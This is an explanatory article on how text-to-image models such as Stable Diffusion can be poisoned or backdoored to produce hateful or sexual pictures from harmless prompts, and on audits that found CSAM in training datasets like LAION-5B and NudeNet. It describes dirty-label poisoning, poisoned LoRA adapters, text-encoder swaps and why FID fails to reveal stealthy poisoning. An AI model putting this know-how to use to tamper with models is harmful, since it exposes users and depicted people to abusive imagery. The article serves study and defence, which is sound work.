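# Poisoning image generators to produce explicit or disturbing pictures from harmless prompts

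## How a text-to-image model learns from captions, and what poisoning changes

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. It learns what words mean from captioned pictures, most of them copied from the web, so someone who alters those pictures or the finished model can change what a word produces. Tampering with a model's training data or training process is called poisoning.

A benign prompt is one that asks for nothing sexual, violent or hateful, such as "a photo of a cat". In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) altered copies of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, so that this prompt produced a hateful cartoon instead of a cat. Changing the wording to "a picture of a cat" made little difference. The researchers also report that the method works for sexual images.

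### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design, which removes noise from a latent instead of from pixels. A latent is a compressed grid of numbers that keeps the content of a picture and drops detail the eye hardly notices. Using latents means that both training and generation need much less computation.

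Three networks handle a prompt in turn. A text encoder converts the words into vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for their meaning. In Stable Diffusion, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) explains, the encoder typically comes ready-made from CLIP, a separate network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. The program then fills a latent with random noise. A denoising network, usually of a type known as a U-Net, estimates the noise in that latent, the program removes a portion of it, and the cycle repeats, often for dozens of steps. Finally an image decoder expands the cleaned latent into pixels. Wu and colleagues put the whole path into one line:

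$$i = \text{Decoder}\big(\text{UNet}(z^{(T)},\ \text{CLIP}(p),\ T \to 0)\big)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $z^{(T)}$ the starting noise, $T \to 0$ the countdown through the steps and $i$ the finished image. Later models vary the parts. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, for instance, added a second text encoder and used a U-Net three times larger.

The words reach the picture through cross-attention, the layers through which prompt words influence regions of the picture. Rombach and colleagues define it as

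$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$ holds one row of numbers (a "query") for each position in the half-finished picture. $K$ and $V$ ("keys" and "values") each hold one row for every word or word fragment in the prompt. Three learned matrices produce $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ is the length of a query or key. At each position, the layer compares the query with every key, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The position then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the result as a soft alignment between prompt and picture. Plotting the weights makes this alignment visible. In the maps in *A-STAR* (2023), the weights for "cat" are concentrated where the cat appears.

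How such a model renders the word "cat" therefore depends on the text encoder's vector for the word, the matrices that turn this vector into keys and values, and the rest of the denoising network. Published attacks have tampered with each of these.

### What training rewards

To train the denoising network, a developer takes a captioned picture, compresses it into a latent and mixes in a known amount of random noise. The network receives the noisy latent together with the caption and has to estimate the noise. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the squared gap between the estimate and the noise actually added, averaged over many pictures, captions and noise levels. Rombach and colleagues write it as

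$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\Big[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\Big]$$

- $x$ is a training picture, $\mathcal{E}(x)$ its latent and $y$ its caption.
- $\epsilon$ is the added noise, random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- $t$ is the step, which fixes how much noise goes in, and $z_t$ is the latent with that noise in it.
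- $\tau_\theta$ is the text encoder, $\epsilon_\theta$ the denoising network, and $\theta$ stands for their adjustable weights.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ the sum of squared differences.

No term in this formula measures whether $y$ accurately describes $x$. Training lowers the loss for whatever picture accompanies a caption, which is the basic reason poisoning works. If an attacker adds enough dirty-label data (training pairs whose caption does not match the picture) in which "a photo of a cat" accompanies a hateful cartoon, the weights that best fit the data will steer noise towards the cartoon for that caption. Training fits these pairs as well as it fits correct ones, so a falling loss does not warn the developer of the poisoning.

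### Pretraining, fine-tuning, adapters and merges

Pretraining, which first sets the denoising network's weights, requires web-scale collections such as LAION-5B, a public index of billions of captioned pictures. It produces a checkpoint, a saved full set of model weights that others can download. Fine-tuning continues training from a checkpoint, commonly with the same loss, on a much smaller set chosen for a particular purpose. A handful of bad pairs, negligible among billions, can make up a large share of a fine-tuning set, so an attacker needs far fewer of them than in pretraining.

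Full fine-tuning yields another large file. A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file of low-rank weight changes that gives a base model a new style or subject. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, give the rule for each layer that the adapter touches:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,BA$$

$W$ is the layer's original matrix, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and it stays frozen. Training adjusts only $B$, which is $m$ by $r$, and $A$, which is $r$ by $n$, with $r$ much smaller than $m$ or $n$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and $r = 8$, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The user sets $\alpha$, typically between 0 and 1, to control the strength of the adapter's effect. Adapter files are often between 2 and 200 megabytes, and people share them in large numbers. Chen and colleagues cite a case study that reported 868,069 adapters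 trained per month on one sharing site, Civitai.

A model merge is a new model made by combining the weights of several checkpoints or adapters. In the simplest case, a user adds up the changes from two or three adapters, each with its own $\alpha$. Merging requires no training or pictures, so the person merging has no dataset to inspect. Users often upload successful merges for others to download, and by then the origin of the components may be hard to trace.

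### Poisoning, backdoors and jailbreaks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary for attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning the attacker controls part of the training data, and in model poisoning the attacker controls the model's parameters. Either can produce a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen signal, or trigger. The trigger may be a character, a word, a phrase or a meaning. (On sharing sites, "trigger word" also has a harmless sense, the advertised word that activates an adapter's style.) The cat example is trigger-free poisoning, which acts on an ordinary word or concept instead of a special signal.

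A jailbreak differs from poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack in which the system's primary user uses prompts to get around restrictions on what the model may produce.

| | Who acts, and when | What the user types | Who usually suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user, after release | A prompt crafted to defeat the restrictions | People whom the picture depicts or reaches |
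| Trigger-free poisoning | An attacker, before the user gets the model | An ordinary prompt | The user, and the service that runs the model |
| Backdoor | An attacker, before the user gets the model | A prompt that contains the trigger | The user, if the trigger is something people type by chance |

Wu and colleagues make the same distinction between passive misuse of what a model already contains and "proactive" generation from benign prompts. They first describe harm to users, particularly members of a community the attacker targets by choosing words they are likely to type. The company that runs the service may also lose its users' trust. Other people may see nothing wrong with the picture until they learn what the symbol means.

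Some backdoors are meant for the attacker's own use. In one scenario that Chen and colleagues tested, only the attacker knows the trigger, and the adapter works as advertised for everyone else. The attacker can then privately get illicit pictures out of other people's models, which is close to having a jailbreak prepared in advance. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on diffusion models, also lists evading safety filters as a use for backdoors. An experiment with a secret trigger is therefore weak evidence about what an unsuspecting person would see, even if the attack succeeds every time.

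### What an attacker needs access to

An attacker with the least access can only publish pictures on the web with false captions and hope that somebody collects them for training. Dataset publishers may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pictures, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content. Publishers can counter this by issuing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file for downloaders to check. The attacker cannot know how many of the planted pairs will survive filtering, or which model will be trained on them.

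An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data is more likely to succeed because the dataset is smaller. An outside contractor who carries out the fine-tuning is even more likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues assume this second kind of attacker, who has full control of the procedure.

An attacker can also release altered weights on a public sharing site, as a checkpoint or an adapter, and can choose which part of the model to alter. Rickrolling the Artist, an attack described in *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), replaces the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) compares tampering with the text encoder alone, with the key and value matrices of cross-attention, and with layers throughout the denoising network. According to *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), earlier backdoor methods are limited in practice because the victim has to download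 a base model that the attacker has already compromised. A poisoned adapter avoids this requirement, because users expect to add adapters from strangers to a base model they trust.

An attacker who can change the code that trains or runs the model has the most freedom. Vassilev and colleagues list this capability for predictive systems, with random number generators and third-party libraries as examples, and image generators also rely on shared libraries. The capability matters for one family of attacks that Lin and colleagues include, where the trigger is in the starting noise. Ordinary users don't enter the noise themselves, so someone would have to control the software that generates it.

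The attacker gains more control over the result with each step in this sequence, but does not reach more people. Pictures planted on the web could affect developers who have never heard of the attacker, while a poisoned checkpoint harms only people who use that file or something built from it.

Developers have two common tools against unsafe pictures, whatever their origin. One is concept erasure, which means editing a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content, such as nudity or a particular person's face. A model edited this way is called an erased model, and its protection comes from the changed weights.

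A safety checker is a separate classifier that examines finished pictures and blocks those that look unsafe. It does not change the generator, so it helps only when it detects an unsafe picture.

### How researchers measure success and stealth

An attacker wants the intended picture to appear when it should and the model to look normal otherwise, and researchers measure these two goals separately. They usually measure the first by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended content appears. A person or a program has to judge each picture. In their tests with celebrities, Braun and colleagues used a face classifier and counted how often it recognised the target person in pictures made from trigger prompts. Lin and colleagues used an image classifier for some attacks and the multimodal model GPT-4o for most. Success rates from different studies are not directly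 comparable, because a lenient judge raises the rate and a strict one lowers it.

Wu and colleagues instead measured how closely each generated picture resembled the target image. They used a network to turn both images into vectors, calculated their cosine similarity (how closely the vectors point the same way) and averaged the results over 100 pictures. Their strongest case with the cat prompt reached 81.34%. However, when they compared pictures of cats with pictures of trucks from the untouched model, the average was 60.49%. A score of 50 or 60% may therefore reflect little more than that both images are pictures, and does not mean that the attack half succeeded.

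For stealth, the common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which expresses how far generated pictures differ as a set from real ones; lower is better. An image-recognition network reduces every picture to a list of features, and the formula compares the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The $\mu$ terms are the average features of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) pictures, the $\Sigma$ terms are covariance matrices that describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Wu and colleagues computed FID on 2,000 everyday captions. The untouched model scored 40.404 and one crudely poisoned model scored 91.853, a difference that a careful buyer would notice. But a version designed to be stealthy, with a different target image, scored 40.432, and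 its cat prompt still produced the main features of that image. Because FID averages over the whole test set, a model poisoned on a single phrase can score almost the same as an untouched one.

Other measures fill some of the gap. Lin and colleagues also score how well pictures from clean prompts match their text, and whether a triggered picture keeps the rest of what the user asked for. Chen and colleagues track an "error trigger rate" for hidden content that appears by accident in normal use. All of these measures depend on the prompts the researchers thought to try.

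The evidence on harmful pictures from harmless prompts comes from several kinds of work. Auditors have searched training collections for pornography and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and others have examined the outputs of models with no known attack. Laboratory teams poison models under controlled conditions. Field tests follow altered adapters and merges onto real sharing sites, and tests of defences measure what checkers and backdoor detectors catch. Incident records cover what people have done outside the laboratory, but include only cases that someone noticed and recorded.

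## Abuse imagery and pornography found by audits of training data

A developer who gathers captioned pictures from the web also gathers pornography, hateful captions and some CSAM, even if no attacker has planted any. Much of the published work on the prevalence of such material covers datasets from LAION, a non-profit research organisation, because LAION released them openly while many companies keep theirs closed.

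### A list of links instead of a store of pictures

According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, each of the 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B consists of a picture's web address and its alt text, the short description that a website supplies for people who cannot see the image. LAION took the addresses from Common Crawl, a freely available index of the web. It downloaded the pictures, used CLIP to discard those that did not fit their descriptions, and then deleted its copies. Anyone who wants to train on LAION-5B has to download the pictures from the original websites.

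This design complicates removal. If a website deletes an abusive picture, everyone who downloaded it earlier still has it. If LAION deletes the link, the picture stays online, and so do older copies of the list. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the data. Links also stop working over time, so two developers who download the pictures from the same list in different years train on different sets.

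When LAION announced LAION-5B, it described the dataset as uncurated and warned that the links might lead to strongly disturbing content. It supplied tags from its own classifier so that users could extract a "safe" subset, but said this subset might still contain harmful content.

### Pornography and hate in the earlier audits

The first warnings concerned LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found that it contained pictures and captions of rape and pornography, malign stereotypes, and racist and ethnic slurs. Google's developers also audited LAION-400M for their text-to-image model, Imagen, and judged it unfit for public use. Google later said that only the first research version of Imagen, which it never released, had used LAION-400M.

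Birhane and other colleagues then examined captions in *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023). According to a summary in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), they ran a pretrained hate-speech model on the alt texts of 3.2 million image-text pairs from LAION-400M and 12 million from LAION-2B, the much larger English-language part of LAION-5B. LAION-2B had the higher rate of hateful text, which suggests that collecting more of the web can increase the share of such text. This is limited evidence for a general claim about size, because it comes from only two datasets, which may differ in other ways.

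An audit that examines only text also cannot count pornographic pictures with bland captions. For harmless prompts, these pictures matter more than ordinary portraits with hateful captions, because training teaches the model to associate a picture with the words in its caption.

### How the Stanford audit worked

By 2023 people who worked with LAION-5B had exchanged anecdotes about abuse imagery in it, but nobody had measured how much there was, partly because searching for or viewing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in the United States, even for research. Responses to complaints could also be slow. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) describes a user who reported a suspicious entry in August 2022 and got a reply from a LAION-5B engineer seven months later.

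David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began a systematic search in September 2023 and published it that December as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). He relied mainly on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from files. Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies, since changing a single pixel gives a different fingerprint. Perceptual hashes reflect what the picture looks like, so a resized or recompressed copy can still match. Child protection organisations keep databases of hashes of known abuse images, which allow others to detect those images without looking at them.

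Thiel described the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He sent web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. His team neither viewed nor kept the pictures. When PhotoDNA found a match, the address went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff can legally examine such material. The staff confirmed the match, rejected it, or recorded that they could not tell the person's age. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of suspected CSAM, supplied cryptographic hashes for a second comparison.

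Hashes can find only pictures somebody has already catalogued. To find others, Thiel looked for pictures related to the confirmed ones and used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit. The strongest candidates again went to the Canadian centre.

The audit found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside parties validated 1,008. The remaining 2,218 lacked that confirmation, which does not make them false alarms. Even the larger figure amounts to about one entry in 1.8 million. As 404 Media reports, Thiel nevertheless called the result "inherently a significant undercount", for four reasons:

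- The hash databases are incomplete.
- Some pictures had gone offline before the audit.
- He had no access to the pictures that LAION originally downloaded.
- The classifiers that flag unsafe content, which he used to choose what to check, miss some of it.

About 30% of the addresses that Thiel checked were dead. He told Hendrix that the true number was therefore probably at least 30% higher, and that his "gut feeling" was two to five times what he had found. The first estimate assumes that the dead links had led to abuse imagery at least as often as the live ones, which Thiel thought likely because websites have a strong reason to take such pictures down. He offered no calculation for the second estimate.

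Before release, LAION had tried to filter out underage sexual content with keywords and CLIP, apparently without consulting child-safety specialists. Thiel argued that with their help LAION could have checked every picture against the hash databases while assembling the dataset and excluded all the known material.

### Withdrawal and the cleaned list

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report appeared. LAION (2023) emphasised that day that the datasets offered only links to public web content. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist and not from Stanford, which left it little time to act.

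Thiel had first hoped to delete the bad entries and restore the rest, but a public record of exactly those deletions would direct people to the material. He came to think that anyone who wanted to keep using the datasets would have to change them much more drastically, for example by removing all explicit pictures or all pictures of children.

In August 2024, LAION published a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). It had matched its entries against more than 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove abuse imagery from the web, and against hashes from Thiel. Staff did not have to open any links, because LAION had computed hashes for all its pictures in 2023 so that downloaders could detect deliberate poisoning. LAION removed 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. It removed tens of millions of other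 entries at the same time, so that comparing the old and new lists would not reveal which links were abusive. It also deleted links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information. About 5.5 billion pairs remain.

LAION's figure of 2,236 links covers only material that its partner organisations knew of in July 2024, so it leaves out abuse pictures that nobody had catalogued. It could also miss altered copies of known pictures, because both organisations supplied cryptographic hashes, which don't match a copy with even a slight alteration. LAION nevertheless calls the figure a strict upper bound and says that it refutes claims of many thousands of links.

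LAION adds that about 1,228 of the links were probably dead already. People who download the pictures today can't get them from dead links, but existing models may have been trained on them, because a link that had died by December 2023 may still have worked when a developer downloaded the training set a year or more earlier. The number of abuse pictures that reached any particular model is unknown, and some of the evidence needed to determine it has disappeared.

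Deleting links from LAION's list does not change models that have already been trained. A developer would have to retrain or edit a model to alter what it learned. Thiel told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models". His report recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early and very popular version, unless somebody had added safety measures. He guessed that there were thousands of such models. IEEE Spectrum later found that Hugging Face, the main public host of AI models, no longer offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 for download, while another large site still carried it and hundreds of its derivatives.

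### NudeNet and the companies' own scans

Collections made for purposes other than image generation can also contain abuse imagery. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (Canadian Centre for Child Protection, 2025) covers NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures for training programs that detect nudity. Using image matching and manual review, the centre found nearly 680 pictures that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The centre did not search for abuse material it had not seen before, so this too is probably an undercount.

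The share, roughly one picture in 1,000, is far higher than in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough because the centre counted a wider category of harmful pictures and NudeNet's makers had deliberately collected nudity, partly from pornographic websites. The dataset had circulated since June 2019, and the centre identified more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works it examined more closely, 13 had used the pictures and 29 the classifier. Some researchers who wanted to make image generators safer may therefore have handled illegal material without knowing it. The centre sent a removal notice to the site that distributed the dataset, and the site no longer offers the identified pictures.

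Companies with closed datasets have disclosed much less, and outsiders cannot check their claims. The largest disclosure came in January 2026, in a Bloomberg investigation that The Star published as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). In 2025, Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected CSAM in data it had gathered to train AI models. Amazon said it had removed the material before training and knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM.

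Google and OpenAI said that they too scan training data and had found and reported potential CSAM. Meta said that it scans but would not say whether it had found anything. Anthropic said that it scans and had reported none from its training data. According to NCMEC, companies other than Amazon sent very few such reports, but those reports had enough detail for the police to act on. Amazon did not say in its reports where the pictures came from. It said that it had obtained the data from external sources and did not have this information.

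These reports are a poor measure of contamination. Amazon set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, and acknowledged "a high percentage of false positives". Without the false-positive rate and the number of files scanned, nobody can work out what share of the data was abusive.

The reports also misled people about what AI models produce. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick both for pictures that a model made and for real pictures they found in training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how newspapers and politicians took the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025 as evidence of large amounts of AI-generated abuse imagery. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, or 78%, and said that none were about generated pictures.

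### Direct training or combination

A model may produce abuse imagery without any later tampering for two possible reasons. It may have learned from abuse imagery in its training data, or it may combine what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children. The second could happen even if the model never trained on a real example of abuse imagery.

These models routinely combine concepts, such as an animal and a costume that no such animal has ever worn. Thiel told Hendrix that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are "really good at combining concepts". The makeup of the training data also supports combination as the explanation, since adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children are both vastly more common in web data than the few thousand items the audit found. Training averages its loss over all pairs, so material that makes up one pair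 in 1.8 million has very little direct weight.

Abuse imagery can be harmful even when it is rare in the training data. The same picture can occur many times in a web collection, and each copy adds to its influence. *Into the LAIONs Den* cites an estimate that nearly 30% of LAION-2B's English image-text pairs, some 700 million, are duplicates. Thiel was particularly concerned about repeated abuse images because they could lead a model to reproduce the likeness of a particular victim, which a model's ability to combine separate concepts would not explain on its own. A few pictures may also make up a large share of those with an unusual caption, even though they are a negligible share of the whole dataset.

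Thiel wrote that the amount of CSAM did not necessarily mean that it "drastically influences the output of the model" beyond the effect of combining concepts, but that it probably had some influence. The Observatory's announcement instead emphasized models "trained directly on CSAM". A case study on Thorn's work from Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition, attributes the high risk of Stable Diffusion 1.5 both to CSAM in the training data and to training on explicit pictures of adults alongside harmless pictures of children. It adds that some offenders have fine-tuned models on abuse imagery themselves. A picture that investigators find may therefore reflect this later fine-tuning and reveal little about the original training data.

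An audit can establish that a dataset contained abuse imagery or links to it. Showing that this imagery affected a model's pictures also requires evidence that the links worked when the developer downloaded the data, that the images passed the developer's filters, and that the model would have behaved differently without them. For Stable Diffusion, the filtering was in dispute. Stability AI, the company behind most versions, told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B and that another company, RunwayML, had released version 1.5. Thiel said that the first models had used a broad cross-section of the dataset, including the explicit part. A direct test of whether the images changed a model's behavior would compare two models whose training data differed only in those images, but researchers cannot lawfully run it with real CSAM.

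What developers should do depends on how models become able to produce abuse images. If models learn this only from abuse images in the training data, removing every known one would largely solve the problem. If they can also do it by combining sexual content with ordinary pictures of children, even a model trained on no abuse images could produce them, and developers would have to avoid including both kinds of material in the same training set.

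### What Stable Diffusion 2 adds

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) gives a formal description of this broader kind of filtering. Let $D$ be a dataset of pictures $x$ with captions $t$, and $C'$ the set of concepts that the developer wants to exclude. The developer takes out every pair whose picture depicts one of these concepts and trains on the rest:

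$$D_{\text{train}} = D \setminus \bigcup_{c \in C'} \{(x,t) : L_c(x) = 1\}$$

where $L_c(x)$ equals 1 if picture $x$ depicts concept $c$ and 0 otherwise, $\setminus$ means "without", and $\bigcup$ pools the pairs for all the excluded concepts. In practice a classifier has to stand in for $L_c$, so every picture that it misses stays in the training set. The choice of $C'$ matters just as much. Excluding all people would prevent abuse imagery, but would leave a model far less useful than any on the market. Excluding children is a smaller sacrifice, but requires a clear definition of what counts as a child in a picture.

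Stability AI tried a filter of this kind on sexual content. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained on a wide range of explicit material, but for the version 2 models the company removed the pictures that a classifier had rated most likely to be explicit. This gave researchers a partial natural experiment, because they could compare a widely used model family before and after filtering. Later studies showed that the version 2 models could still generate sexually explicit pictures, either because enough explicit material had passed the filter or because the models could generalize from the milder pictures that remained.

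The experiment cannot show which of the two explanations of abuse imagery is correct. A filter against explicit pictures removes both adult pornography and abuse images, so any improvement could come from removing either. Stability AI also replaced the text encoder between the two versions, which by itself changes how a model responds to words. The finding about version 2 concerns sexual content in general, so it is only indirect evidence of how the model would depict children.

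## Sexualised and violent images found by audits of model outputs

Text-to-image models return some sexual and violent pictures for ordinary prompts even when nobody has attacked the models. Researchers have measured how often this happens by running large sets of prompts through released models and classifying the results. Anyone who suspects that a model has been poisoned has to compare how often it produces such pictures with these background rates.

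### Sexual objectification in CLIP

In psychology, sexual objectification means treating a person as a body, or a collection of body parts, valued mainly for its use to others. People who see a woman this way tend to attribute fewer emotions, thoughts and intentions to her. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) adapts psychologists' tests of this bias to nine CLIP-type models.

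One test used photographs of ten women who showed the same emotions twice, once in a black shirt and once in a bra. In CLIP, a high cosine similarity between a phrase and a picture means that they fit together, so the researchers could check whether "angry woman" fitted the clothed pictures better than the partly clothed ones. For each picture $w$ they calculated

$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

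where $A$ holds phrases that name the emotion and $B$ the same phrases without it. They then compared the clothed pictures $X$ with the partly clothed pictures $Y$:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

A positive $d$ means the model links the emotion more closely with the clothed pictures, and by convention 0.8 is a large effect. Seven of the nine models showed a significant effect for clearly expressed anger, with $d$ between 0.70 and 1.37, and five did for clearly expressed sadness. The results for happiness were inconsistent.

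This test cannot show a difference between women and men because there is no matching set of photographs of men. For a test that could, the researchers collected 20 ordinary photographs each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives, and measured whether each picture lay closer to phrases about the profession or to phrases about sex. The women's pictures were significantly more closely associated with the sexual phrases than the men's in eight of the nine models for executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists.

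These findings apply only partly to Stable Diffusion. At the time, it used the text encoder from a version of CLIP that showed no significant effect for anger or sadness, but did show the bias for doctors and executives.

Wolfe and colleagues also generated pictures from prompts that gave only an age and a gender. They used Stable Diffusion and VQGAN-CLIP, an older generator steered by CLIP. An automatic detector flagged pictures of girls and young women as sexual far more often than pictures of boys and young men. The gap also appeared for prompts about minors, and the researchers did not look at those pictures.

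### How the association reaches a picture

A prompt such as "a woman" doesn't specify clothing, pose or framing, so the model fills them in with whatever its training made likely. If a word mostly accompanies sexual pictures on the web, the model is likely to add sexual details when a prompt uses that word. This can happen even when the captions are accurate, unlike in a dirty-label attack, which uses false ones.

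The association can be learned in both CLIP and the denoising network. CLIP's training pulls the vector of a caption towards the vector of its picture and pushes it away from those of other pictures, so the vector of a word that often accompanies sexual pictures ends up close to theirs. CLIP models learn other social impressions too. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues studied 43 CLIP models in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* and found evidence of human-like biases in how the models rate faces. The denoising network also trains on captioned web pictures, so it can learn the same association.

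In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) compared nudity in Stable Diffusion's training data with nudity in its output. They searched the training data for the 100 pictures closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90% of them, compared with an average of 22% for 50 countries. They then used the same kind of prompt for each country to generate 100 pictures per prompt. A nudity classifier found exposed genitals in more than 75% of the pictures for Japan, compared with an average of 35%.

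The match between data and output suggests a link, but the search relied on CLIP, whose own associations may have helped to select nude pictures. The 90% therefore does not measure how often web captions with the word "Japanese" accompany nudity.

The researchers found that the bias was weaker but still present in Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. Some of it may come from the text encoder, because the filter did not cover the encoder's training data, but gaps in the filter could also explain the result.

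### Women of colour and the wording of prompts

The word "body" is ambiguous and might produce nudity for any country. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) used more neutral wording, asking Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a front-facing photo" of a person. They varied the gender and place, and generated 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts. They were studying stereotypes of gender and nationality, and noticed the sexualisation only when the software began to replace pictures with black squares.

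A detector then scored how "sexy" and how "neutral" the pictures looked. The average "sexy" score was 0.04 for men and 0.26 for women. Women from Venezuela averaged 0.77, from Colombia 0.73, from Peru 0.63 and from Mexico 0.62, compared with 0.32 for women from the United States. The safety checker had withheld 17 of the 150 pictures of Venezuelan, Colombian and Peruvian women, so the true averages for those countries were probably higher.

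The evidence is weaker for two other groups that Ghosh and Caliskan name. Images of Indian women scored 0.39 for "sexy" and 0.77 for "neutral", so on average they did not meet the study's criterion of a higher "sexy" score than "neutral" score. Images of Egyptian women scored 0.28 for "sexy", below those of American women. In several cases the two averages add up to more than 1, which should not happen if they are probabilities of separate categories, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

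Japan came first in Schramowski and colleagues' test but had one of the lowest scores here, 0.13. The studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion, different detectors and different wording, so it is unclear which of these changed the result. Although both studies found large differences between nationalities, they don't support a general ranking of which women these models sexualise most.

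### Harmless captions and provocative prompts

A rate of unsafe output depends on the prompts and on the judge as well as on the model. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, make this explicit in their definition:

$$q_G(\theta;\pi) = \Pr_{t \sim \pi,\; y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid t)}\big[G(y) = 1\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\pi$ is the collection from which the prompts $t$ come, $y$ is a generated picture, and $G$ is the classifier, which returns 1 for an unsafe picture. Changing only $\pi$ can raise the share of pictures classified as unsafe from under 1% to over 50%.

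In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) audited Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion, DALL·E mini and an open imitation of DALL·E 2. They generated three pictures per prompt and counted a picture as unsafe if it was sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. Including political pictures makes their definition broader than most.

Their harmless prompts were 500 captions of everyday scenes. A classifier flagged about 30 of the 6,000 pictures, including 0.27% of those from Stable Diffusion and from the DALL·E 2 imitation, and 0.73% of those from the other two models. The researchers looked at the flagged pictures and confirmed only that some were unsafe. In one case, Stable Diffusion had produced a sexually explicit picture from a caption about a teddy bear asleep on a woman's chest.

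The other three sets were meant to provoke unsafe pictures. Qu and colleagues report an overall rate of 14.56%, but it combines all four sets and would change with the number of harmless captions included.

Schramowski and colleagues built a benchmark called I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") from 4,703 prompts written by real users. The prompts cover hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, but two image classifiers together flagged 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the prompts with its safety measures off. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

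| Prompts | How the researchers chose them | Share of pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday captions (Qu and colleagues) | Random sample from a standard dataset | 0.50% |
| Message-board posts (Qu and colleagues) | High toxicity score | 15.83% |
| Users' image prompts (Qu and colleagues) | Search for unsafe themes | 27.72% |
| Fill-in template (Qu and colleagues) | Written to request unsafe content | 50.56% |
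| I2P (Schramowski and colleagues) | Search for pictures that match unsafe themes | 39% |

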